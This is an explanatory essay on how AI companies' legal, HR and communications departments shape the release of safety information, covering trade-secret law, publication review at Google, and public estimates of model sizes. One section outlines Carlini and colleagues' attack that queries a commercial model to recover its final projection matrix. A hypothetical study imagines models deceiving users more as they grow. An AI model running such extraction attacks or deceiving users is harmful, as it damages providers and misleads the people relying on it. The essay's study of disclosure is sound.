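# How legal, HR and communications departments affect the sharing of safety information by AI companies

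## What these departments protect, and why their usual answer is no

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, learn things about those systems before anyone else does. Their staff test models before release, see where they fail, and know how far the company has kept its safety promises. Some of what they know is safety-relevant information, meaning facts that would change an informed outsider's estimate of how dangerous an AI system is or how well the company is managing that danger. Outside researchers, governments, rival developers and the public can act on these facts only if someone at the company shares them.

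Legal, human resources (HR) and communications departments largely decide whether AI companies share safety information. In nearly every large firm, these departments apply a standing rule, the protective default, which keeps information inside the company unless someone with authority approves its release. The rule is much older than AI and is sensible for most of what a company knows. It becomes a problem when the information concerns a danger to people outside the company, because the rule still applies and the information can stay inside without anyone deciding to hide it.

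### What each department does

The legal department checks contracts, works out which laws apply to the company, defends it in court and protects its secrets. It checks draft blog posts for sentences that a plaintiff could quote or that break a promise of confidentiality to a supplier. HR hires people, writes their contracts, handles complaints and discipline, and settles the terms on which people leave. Much of its secrecy protects staff, such as someone who reports a manager for harassment or someone wrongly accused by a colleague. The communications department answers journalists, approves interviews and edits announcements. Part of its job is to prevent the press from reporting an engineer's offhand guess as an admission by the company.

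Four legal terms come up often in this work. Their meanings under US law matter most, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American companies.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* gives the formula for Coca-Cola and Google's search algorithm as examples. At an AI company, a trade secret might be the mixture of data used to train a model. Owners don't register trade secrets as they do patents, but they have to treat them as secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts of California and other western states, information qualifies only if it is not generally known, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because of the secrecy. The requirement to take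 reasonable measures explains a good deal of corporate behaviour, because a company that lets its engineers discuss training methods at conferences may lose its legal protection against someone who steals them. The measures don't have to be perfect, though. Prosecutors need not prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret, and the skills an employee develops on the job are not trade secrets.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal confidential information. A testing firm might sign one before an AI company lets it try an unreleased model. Employees commonly sign something similar when they join, and the company can later cite these agreements as evidence that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret.

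Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The federal *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* lets a party obtain any "nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if a judge would not admit it as evidence at trial. If a family sued over harm that a chatbot did to a child, the company would have to give the family's lawyers its engineers' messages from the months before, such as "we keep seeing this in testing".

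Discovery covers only nonprivileged material, and legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. An engineer's email asking the company's lawyer whether the law requires reporting a failed test would normally be privileged, but the test results would not be, even if the engineer copied a lawyer into the thread.

### How a no comes about

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at an AI company finds a flaw in a public test that several companies use to check the filters that catch dangerous requests. The test gives scores that are too high, so weak filters look sound. The researcher writes a two-page note so that other developers can recheck their filters. The note contains no attack method or business plan, but it is awkward for the company, which quoted its own score on the test in an announcement last spring.

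The note goes first to people whose job is to protect something other than safety. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, described the general pattern in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Anyone who pictures a large organisation as a single decision maker with a single objective will predict its behaviour badly. Nanda argued that a firm with more than about a thousand people has to delegate. It makes different people responsible for protecting different things that matter to it, and each person speaks up for their own.

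According to one safety researcher's first-hand account, the Google DeepMind staff who decide whether employees can talk to a journalist are there roughly to advance the company's image goals while keeping publicity risk low. Nobody expects them to judge whether a safety issue matters enough to the world that staff should discuss it publicly. Someone more senior could make that judgement, but senior people are extremely busy and employees need a good reason to approach them. Parts of the bureaucracy can drift far from what the company's leaders would endorse because the leaders are paying attention to other things. Safety researchers disagree about how frank they should be on podcasts under these conditions. This account comes from inside one company, and other firms may do better or worse, but it is plausible without any special facts about Google.

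Reviewers also risk blame when they approve a note. If a customer complains that the company advertised an inflated score, somebody will ask who approved the note admitting it. But if the reviewer blocks the note and another company's weak filter lets something terrible through a year later, nobody will trace the harm back to that decision, so a reviewer can refuse everything without being blamed.

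The note almost entirely benefits people outside the company, namely other developers and the people whom better filters protect. The company also benefits somewhat, through its reputation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an analysis of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish and why, lists reputation among the companies' incentives to do safety work, since a good name probably helps to attract talent and customers. But that benefit comes slowly, and a reviewer will rarely see it credited to a particular approval.

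Review also takes time, and when the default is to withhold information, delay has the same effect as refusal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to the passage in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI waited six months. Requiring several approvals can mean that most requests are refused even if each reviewer approves most of them. If four reviewers each approve 80 per cent of requests, and their judgements are independent, only 41 per cent of requests get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real reviewers influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

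The researcher can appeal, but that means taking up a senior person's time over a two-page note and using up some goodwill that might matter more another day. Most people will let it go, and no one else is likely to take it up. A disclosure can also fail without anyone opposing it. Nanda pointed out that companies generally employ nobody whose sole job is to look across the whole firm for missed opportunities, and added that many useful things happen very late or never unless a safety team pushes them through, even though no one inside would mind them.

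A made-up example shows how lopsided the result can be. The note has a 10 per cent chance of prompting repairs that prevent $20 million of harm, so its expected benefit is $2 million. The company captures 1 per cent of that, or $20,000, through its better reputation. It also faces a 1 per cent chance of a dispute that costs it $3 million, an expected cost of $30,000, and spends $4,000 on staff time. Its expected costs of $34,000 therefore exceed its $20,000 benefit, even though the total expected benefit is $2 million.

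| Whose accounts | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $2,000,000 | $34,000 | +$1,966,000 | Release |
| The company's | $20,000 | $34,000 | −$14,000 | Refuse |
| The reviewer's | $0 | $34,000 | −$34,000 | Refuse |

The bottom two rows both end in refusal, but for different reasons. A company that captures 1 per cent of the benefit will release something only when the total benefit exceeds a hundred times its own cost, here $3.4 million, so it would still release a sufficiently valuable disclosure. A reviewer who counts only the cost puts the benefit at zero, and so would refuse the note however much good it could do. Telling reviewers to consider the company's wider interest would therefore help with some very valuable disclosures but not with this one. Any proposed remedy has to take that into account.

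### Four kinds of information

Releasing a lot of what an AI company knows would not benefit the public, although the calculation assumed it would. A single rule for all information obscures the difference between what would benefit the public and what would not.

The default of withholding information exists to protect commercial secrets, such as chip designs, customer lists or the details of a training method. Outsiders can mostly judge how dangerous a model is without these. It is fine to keep them secret unless somebody can give a specific safety reason to share them.

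Hazardous information differs because releasing it harms the public, not just the company. It consists of details that would help someone cause harm, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. It should not be published, but it often should be shared with a government agency or with other developers whose models have the same weakness. A blanket rule of silence rightly prevents publication but also blocks this limited sharing.

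Other safety-relevant facts are neither commercially valuable secrets nor dangerous to publish, such as whether and when a company ran the tests it promised, or whether a widely quoted figure about its model is wrong. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety testing. A spokesperson said that the tests had taken place before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week after Fortune first received that reply, Google had still not published a card. It is hard to see how a rival or criminal could benefit from learning that a company had tested its model and, in outline, what the tests found. The burden of giving a reason should fall on whoever wants to withhold facts like these.

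Lawyers can overstate how much of a company's information is a trade secret. A failed test arguably has economic value as a secret, since a rival who hears of the failure saves the cost of repeating it. The Ninth Circuit's definition also covers novel compilations of public facts, so even a summary of published material might qualify. Both arguments have some merit, but lawyers could use them to treat almost any document as a trade secret if nobody asks how much its secrecy is worth.

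Most of the hard decisions concern documents that mix useful safety information with details the company has reason to withhold. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the company's early warning sign for helping people with offensive hacking. Outsiders could use that safety information, but the tasks and prompts that produced the result may be hazardous, and the engineering behind the tests may be a trade secret. The obvious solution is to publish the conclusion and withhold the method, but someone has to separate the two, and refusing to release the whole document is quicker.

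In some mixed cases, the safety information can't be separated from the commercially valuable information. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful to users. A company that publishes such an advance makes its rivals' products both safer and better. Someone then has to weigh the safety gain against the commercial loss, but no gatekeeper is responsible for doing so.

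### The case for saying no

Theft is one reason the protective default is easier to defend than its critics tend to allow. In January 2026, jurors convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for stealing thousands of pages of confidential material on the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven counts of trade-secret theft stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*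 (Miller, 2026).

A company lawyer could draw two lessons from the case. The first is that a company has to protect important information beforehand, because the courts are slow and cannot make it secret again. Prosecutors say the thefts began about three years after Ding joined Google in May 2019, and the sentence came in September 2026. The second is that defendants do dispute whether information meets the definition of a trade secret. On the first day of the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), the defence argued that the files did not meet it, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law. Loose enforcement of a company's confidentiality rules makes that argument easier.

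However, Ding took chip blueprints and data-centre designs, which are plainly commercial secrets. The case strongly supports restricting access to such secrets but provides almost no evidence about whether to withhold test results or model cards.

Copying matters for safety as well as for profit. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it can help competitors, and it can affect national security if foreign governments see it. They add that attackers could use some published work on defences to learn how to beat them. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will conclude that guarding its lead is a safety measure. One company may be right that it is the most careful, but they can't all be right, and each has a motive to believe it about itself.

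Careless statements do damage too. An early test result may be an artefact of a bad setup, and a correction seldom reaches as many people as the original alarm. Nanda refuses to give a public estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, arguing that people anchor too much on what prominent people say, even outside their expertise. The same caution applies even more to statements made in a company's name. A reviewer who asks "are we sure?" therefore helps the public, provided that someone answers the question and the document then moves towards release.

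The last argument is that sharing information can threaten the company's survival. AI companies have legal duties to keep customers' data private, honour confidentiality agreements with suppliers and not mislead investors. A company that ignored these duties for the sake of openness could end up in court or out of business, and its safety team would be lost with it. This argument justifies some refusals, but only when a particular duty covers the information. Sharing the note about the inflated test scores would not breach a contract or expose anyone's data. To make this argument, a reviewer has to say which duty applies, not just cite "legal risk".

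### Habit or concealment

Silence alone is not enough to support an accusation of concealment, because from outside, a company that has never got round to releasing a fact looks much like one that is hiding it. In some cases nobody has refused permission to publish. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research sometimes stays unpublished because staff may not want to write it up as a paper.

A neutral habit of caution should hold back flattering and unflattering findings of the same kind at about the same rate, so a difference between those rates would be the most useful evidence of concealment. According to the account of the Financial Times report in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the company had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, which looks like concealment. They also said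 that it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company trying to look good would presumably have been glad to publish. A wish to avoid quarrels explains the two complaints at least as well as a wish to hide bad news. The sample is also small and probably skewed. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted, and people whose papers went through smoothly had less reason to talk to a reporter. A list of everything that staff submitted, with the outcome and whether each result flattered the company, would come close to settling the question, but only the company could compile it.

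Failing that, the records of a single decision can help distinguish an unthinking default from concealment. A default typically leaves a request, a slow reply, and perhaps a form refusal from someone who never mentions the danger. Concealment requires someone who understood what the fact meant and chose to withhold it. Signs of that include a memo that discusses the risk to people outside the company and then recommends silence, an instruction to stop recording results, or pressure on the person who raised the matter. A false public statement is even stronger evidence, because someone has to write it, while silence can result from the default alone.

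How a company responds once someone senior hears about the problem also helps show whether it withheld the fact out of habit or by choice. If the company then releases the fact, or gives a specific reason for holding it back, habit was probably the explanation. If a leader learns that the default is blocking a serious warning and leaves it in place, withholding the warning is now a decision, whatever the original cause.

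By these tests, the missing Gemini card remains ambiguous. Google acknowledged that the testing had taken place and promised a report, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide something. Fortune also found that OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research model weeks late, so Google wasn't the only slow firm. But Google still let a week go by after an explicit question from a journalist. The date of the first complete draft, and the name of whoever was holding it that week, would clarify more than any public statement has.

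## Correcting a false public fact: the case of model sizes

A language model's parameter count is how many adjustable numbers it contains. Training changes these numbers until the model predicts text well. OpenAI announced in 2020 that its largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters. The leading American companies have since mostly stopped publishing parameter counts for their best models, so outsiders estimate them, and some of the estimates are badly wrong.

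Many recent models have two parameter counts. In a design called mixture of experts, the model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so it might have a trillion parameters in total but only 50 billion active ones. The total limits how much the model can memorise, while the active count largely determines how much computing it takes to train and run. Public arguments about size often confuse the two.

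Suppose a research group announces that a company's newest model has 6 trillion total parameters. Within a week, the number is on slides about how fast AI is growing. A safety researcher at the company knows that the true figure is 1.2 trillion and asks the communications department for permission to post one sentence: "That estimate is far too high." Communications asks the legal department, which replies that the company doesn't comment on model architecture, and the researcher doesn't post the correction.

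This case is hypothetical, but the protective default could easily produce it. Nobody involved wants the public to believe the false figure. The legal department is protecting the true figure, which the researcher never asked to release.

### What outsiders can work out for themselves

In 2021 OpenAI was selling access to four models named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without saying how big they were. Customers reached them through an API, a service that lets a program send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had printed test scores for eight models of stated sizes, so EleutherAI, an open research group, ran the four API models on the same tests and looked for the closest match. The scores on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, lined up like this:

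| API model | Its score | Closest GPT-3 model | That model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion | 78.9% |

The fit wasn't perfect. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, Curie's accuracy was slightly closer to that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model than to that of the 6.7-billion one. EleutherAI expected small mismatches because its versions of the tests differed a little from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably adjusting the models all the time. It called the evidence suggestive but well short of ironclad.

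The method works only if the unknown model comes from the same family as the known ones. OpenAI later offered a model called text-davinci-002, and customers had every reason to think from its name that it was another GPT-3. OpenAI then published an index of its models for researchers, which listed text-davinci-002 under a new name, GPT-3.5. According to one later recollection, nobody outside OpenAI had really known until then that the model was no longer GPT-3. Anyone who had used text-davinci-002 to publish results on "GPT-3" had mislabelled the model. OpenAI corrected the error with this plain reference page, which is no longer on its site but survives in a web archive.

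Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from its price and speed. In December 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second to each user. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at 55 tokens a second at most, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Bigger models need more hardware to run, so Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, reasoned that GPT-4o had to be far smaller than GPT-4. Erdil modeled the cost of serving tokens from chips rented at $3 an hour and estimated that GPT-4o was roughly an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI never published.

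Estimates like this start to look like facts as people copy them. A Microsoft medical paper printed sizes for several OpenAI models, including about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and about 300 billion for the reasoning model o1-preview. According to a summary by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, a note at the bottom said the sizes were estimates from public articles and had not been officially confirmed. But Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, and a reader who saw only the numbers could easily have taken them for a leak. The GPT-4o figure is the same as Erdil's, perhaps because two methods gave the same result, or perhaps because both figures repeat the same guess.

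In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues came much closer to a direct measurement. Their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describes an attack that sends queries to a commercial model and uses the answers to calculate one part of it, the final projection matrix. One side of that matrix gives the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The attack cost less than $20 for some OpenAI models.

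Knowing a model's width helps to estimate its parameter count. For a standard model without separate experts, the count is roughly 12 × layers × width². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. Someone who knows only the width still has to guess the number of layers, but designers tend to choose that number in rough proportion to the width.

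The team told Google and OpenAI about the attack, and both companies put defences in place. According to TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets*, these outside researchers knew the size of GPT-3.5-turbo but left it out of what they published, because it would harm the product by telling bad actors the model's dimensions. They did publish the attack method, which is more hazardous than the number. That choice is defensible, because the companies had already responded to the attack but could not have patched a published number.

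### Ten trillion or one and a half

In 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, posted a paper called *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. The estimate spread widely on Twitter.

The idea behind it is a good one. A model can store only so many unrelated facts per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters. Li wrote or collected 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty and put them to 89 models whose sizes are public. A straight line fitted the results well:

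score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

To estimate the size of a model whose size was undisclosed, Li measured its score and solved the equation for size. GPT-5.5's score of about 0.72 gives 9.7 trillion parameters. Because the equation uses a logarithm, the estimate is very sensitive to the score, and a score only 0.05 higher would more than double it. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since it is six times the size of the largest of the 89 models, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

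Two researchers then reran Li's code and found two important faults. Li deducted points for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed wildly should have scored below zero on the hardest tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code set them to zero. This raised the small models' scores most and flattened the line, so each extra point translated into more parameters. The researchers also flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because they asked about a scientist who shared a name with another well-cited scientist.

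Repairing both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 41 trillion to under 5 trillion. Models of known size show roughly how far to trust either version. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters. Li's original line gave an estimate of 3.1 trillion, and the repaired one gave 0.68 trillion.

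The two researchers warned readers not to adopt 1.5 trillion parameters as the new answer. Li took the criticism well, recalculated GPT-5.5's size under a range of scoring choices, and got results from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. Li concluded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li had built the project with AI agents in about four days, and nobody else had reviewed it. The check took two people eight to ten hours each, and the public estimate still spanned a factor of 32 afterwards.

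If 9.7 trillion is wrong, as seems likely, then some of OpenAI's staff could have seen that at once.

### Why anyone concerned with safety should care

Regulators and forecasters use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough guide to how capable the model might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to pose systemic risk, and imposes stricter duties to test the model and reduce its risks.

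Outsiders estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

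6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just under the threshold. Doubling the model's size gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, well over it. With this many tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion active parameters, so an error of a little more than 10 per cent in the size estimate is enough to put it on the wrong side. No outside method is nearly that precise. If we assume that GPT-4o used all its parameters on every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the bottom of Erdil's margin of error falls below the threshold and the central estimate falls above it.

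The same formula can be applied to the two figures for GPT-5.5, but they are total parameter counts and the formula needs active parameters. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the parameters are active and training used 15 trillion tokens, then 9.7 trillion parameters would mean about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the threshold, and 1.5 trillion would mean about 6.8 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The real training run surely differed from this, and the formula leaves out later stages of training. But a journalist or parliamentary researcher who wants to know whether a company should have notified the EU has little other information to use.

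A wrong public figure for a model's size shouldn't cause the model to go unreported, because the company is responsible for notifying the regulator and knows the real size. It misleads people who check up on the company and the regulator. If the figure is too high, they may accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. A figure that is too low is worse, because nobody thinks to ask whether the company should have notified the regulator.

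False model sizes also mislead people about where progress comes from. By Erdil's account, the largest models grew from 117 million parameters to 1.8 trillion between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had a fiftieth of that, partly because companies had learned to train smaller models on more data. If the 9.7 trillion figure is false, it encourages people to believe that capability comes from sheer size. People who believe that will watch for giant models and may not look hard at small ones.

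A false size can also mislead research that compares models by size. Suppose a study finds that models with 10 billion parameters deceive their users 10 per cent of the time, and that the rate rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in size. A closed model that is publicly believed to have 9.7 trillion parameters deceives users 40 per cent of the time. The trend predicts 40 per cent at that size, so the result looks normal. If the model actually has 1.5 trillion parameters, the trend predicts 32 per cent, and researchers using the false figure would miss that the model is a good deal more deceptive than expected for its size.

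A correct size would not make such a study sound by itself. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that researchers can reliably compare closed models only in principle. A company may change a model without changing its name. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which results varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company may also have added hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and outsiders cannot tell which part produced a given answer. This weakens the scientific case for demanding exact parameter counts from companies, because researchers would still lack much of the other information they need. It does not justify leaving a false count uncorrected, since that would add a known error to studies that already have unknown ones.

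### The company's reasons

The commercial worry is that a rival who knows a model's active parameter count can estimate what each answer costs to produce, compare that with the price, and work out how far the company could cut prices. Size is also a hint about strategy. A rival who had learned early in 2023 that training smaller models for longer was the better approach might have saved a lot of money.

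These are real reasons to keep the exact figure private, though they are weaker than they look, because rivals can do what Erdil did with better data on what chips cost to run. They hardly apply to saying "that estimate is far too high". A rival planning around 6 trillion parameters would learn something from that statement, and a company might like its rivals to waste money on the wrong target. But few legal departments would want to put that reason in writing, because it means the company is staying silent in order to mislead, and the same silence misleads regulators and safety researchers.

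If a model's true parameter count of 1.2 trillion is a trade secret, it remains one after the company says that 6 trillion is wrong. Lawyers will add that disclosure ends trade-secret protection, which is correct for the exact count, but a denial doesn't disclose that count.

Some people at AI companies also defend secrecy as a safety measure. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge "flat out, we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness, given how powerful AI might become (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods secret, because publishing them would help others build similar models. Knowing a model's parameter count would help them only a little, and learning that someone else's published count is wrong would help even less. Others suspected at the time that OpenAI was withholding details of GPT-4 partly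 because it feared lawsuits over its training text. That would explain secrecy about the data, but not about the parameter count, which doesn't reveal what text the model was trained on.

### Denials that reveal the answer

The best objection to issuing even a short denial is that if a company denies false figures, its silence when someone guesses the true one will confirm the guess.

Suppose four figures for a model's size are in circulation, all look equally likely, and one is right. A journalist asks the company about one of them and gets no reply. If the company usually denies false figures, say nine times in ten, the chance that this one is right rises from 25 per cent to 77 per cent. If the company denies only one false figure in ten, the chance rises only to 27 per cent. This is why intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny anything, true or false, and a careful lawyer will recommend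 the same.

The strength of the objection depends on what the company says and how often. If it says "9.7 trillion is wrong", it rules out a single value, and a rival learns almost nothing. Saying "too high" gives away more, and regularly saying "too high" or "too low" would reveal the approximate size. The repaired interval for GPT-5.5 covers five doublings, from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Someone who published a guess in the middle of the remaining range each time would need only three answers to narrow the size to within a factor of about 1.5.

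Correcting only large errors, such as figures more than three times too high, would still reveal a model's size eventually. Anyone can put out a series of guesses, find the guess at which the denials stop, and divide it by three to get the true size. So a company that wants to make individual corrections has to limit their number, and the simplest limit is one per model, announced beforehand. After that correction, people can't infer anything from the company's silence, because they know it would be silent anyway.

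A company that publishes a range can answer guesses about a model's size without revealing more each time. If it has already said that a model has between 1 and 3 trillion parameters, it can respond to every later guess by pointing to that range. The ends of the range must not be calculated from the true value, though. If a company always gave half and double the real figure, anyone who knew the rule could work out the figure. Standard bands used by every developer, such as 1 to 3 trillion and 3 to 10 trillion, would prevent this.

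### What the company could say

In the invented case, where the public believes 6 trillion and the truth is 1.2 trillion, the options compare as follows.

| Response | What outsiders learn | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, and 6 trillion stands | Nothing directly |
| "That figure is wrong" | 6 trillion is out, but they can't tell in which direction | Very little, if it happens once |
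| A range of 1 to 3 trillion | The size to within a factor of three | A rough idea of its costs |
| Confidential correction | The authors or a regulator learn of the error, and the public may see a withdrawal | Control over who knows |
| Full disclosure | 1.2 trillion | The trade secret and the best clue to its costs |

A company doesn't need to correct most false figures about its models, such as guesses on social media or an estimate that is off by 20 per cent and affects no decision. But it should speak up when people start to rely on a badly wrong number, for instance in a regulatory debate or in safety research.

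"That figure is wrong" is the correction that reveals the least, but readers who hear it about a figure of 6 trillion parameters may decide that the truth is 10 trillion. The researcher's own wording, "far too high", prevents that mistake but reveals some extra information about the model's size, which a company can accept doing once.

The advantage of telling the authors privately is that they can fix the source of the error. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told 80,000 Hours in June 2025 that companies overrate the risk of this kind of sharing. Barnes argued that if a thousand employees already know something, telling three people at METR an anonymised version hardly adds to the exposure. Barnes was referring to information that the company doesn't restrict internally. Telling three more people adds more to the exposure if only a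 few dozen employees know a model's size.

If the company corrects the authors privately, they can't print the true figure, and if they withdraw the paper without explanation, readers will guess why. The company could let them add a line saying it had told them the estimate was several times too high. But that would make the correction public, and it would have been quicker for the company to post it. A private correction makes more sense when the authors need the details to repair their method, or when the error may come from a weakness, like the one Carlini's team found, that the company wants to fix before anyone talks about it.

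The company can give the exact figures to a regulator in confidence, and a regulator has more use for them than the public does. A range of 1 to 3 trillion total parameters cannot show whether a model near the 10²⁵ threshold has passed it, because training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens, and an error of 10 per cent can change the answer. The company could tell everyone else whether training compute passed the threshold. People were using the parameter count to work that out, and a yes or no would reveal much less to a rival about the model's design.

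Full disclosure settles every argument about size, and some developers practise it. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models, which makes the parameter counts public. Publishing an exact count would do more harm to companies that sell access to secret models than it did to DeepSeek. The public would also gain little from having the exact number instead of a threefold range. It would make comparisons between models more precise, but those comparisons have other gaps, as Michaelov and colleagues make clear. A company can therefore reasonably refuse to publish the exact number.

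A company can't reasonably refuse both to publish a size range and to deny a single false figure. If the company had published a range at release and said whether it counted total or active parameters, the 6 trillion figure would not have reached anyone's slides. Even without a range, the legal department could have approved the researcher's sentence denying the figure, on the condition that the company would not comment on the next estimate.

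## Getting safety research through publication review

Large AI companies generally require publication review, which means that a paper, post or talk needs internal approval before it leaves the company. A research paper gives reviewers more to object to than a one-sentence denial of a false figure, because it contains dozens of claims and a reviewer may object to any of them.

### The path of a paper

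The details vary, but a paper usually passes through five sets of people.

| Who reads it | What they ask | What they tend to change |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Is it right, and is it worth the time? | Whether anyone writes the paper at all, and which experiments go in |
| Intellectual-property staff | Does it give away a trade secret or an invention we could patent? | Technical detail and timing |
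| Lawyers | Could someone use this against us in court? | Wording, and sometimes findings |
| Policy staff | How will a government read it? | Framing and timing |
| Communications staff | What will the headline be? | Title, tone and release date |

Someone who can only request changes can still kill a paper by not answering until the conference deadline has passed.

The best public description of publication review from inside a company is an email that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, sent to staff in December 2020 and later put online. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it. Google reviewed every paper its researchers submitted outside the company and required two weeks for the review. A "cross functional team" read each paper, often asked for changes, and sometimes judged it unsuitable for submission.

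Dean also wrote that Google wanted its review to be as rigorous as a journal's, which surprised some of the staff. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked Le Roux's papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). If researchers think reviewers are looking for trade secrets, but reviewers think they may reject a paper for any weakness, nobody can predict which papers will be approved.

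### Rewording at Google

In 2020 Google added another round of scrutiny, the "sensitive topics" review, which three employees said began in June. Reuters reporters described it that December in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Insurance Journal, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services.

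The reporters found at least three papers in which Google had asked the authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One was about recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper instead said that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products.

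Reviewers asked the authors behind another paper, on AI for understanding a foreign language, to soften a reference to Google Translate's mistakes, and they did. The edit looks minor, since the published version still described how they had fixed inaccurate translations.

The third was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. Getting the paper approved took more than 100 emails. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about the lawyers' edits, as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. He said the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google technology, the words "breach"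 and "sensitive", and the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content.

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no problem with the topic, and that the lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately. This is a fair explanation for "breach", which has a legal meaning that a computer scientist could easily get wrong. It doesn't explain "concerns", which is not a legal term, or the deletion of a result.

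### The paper that Google wanted withdrawn

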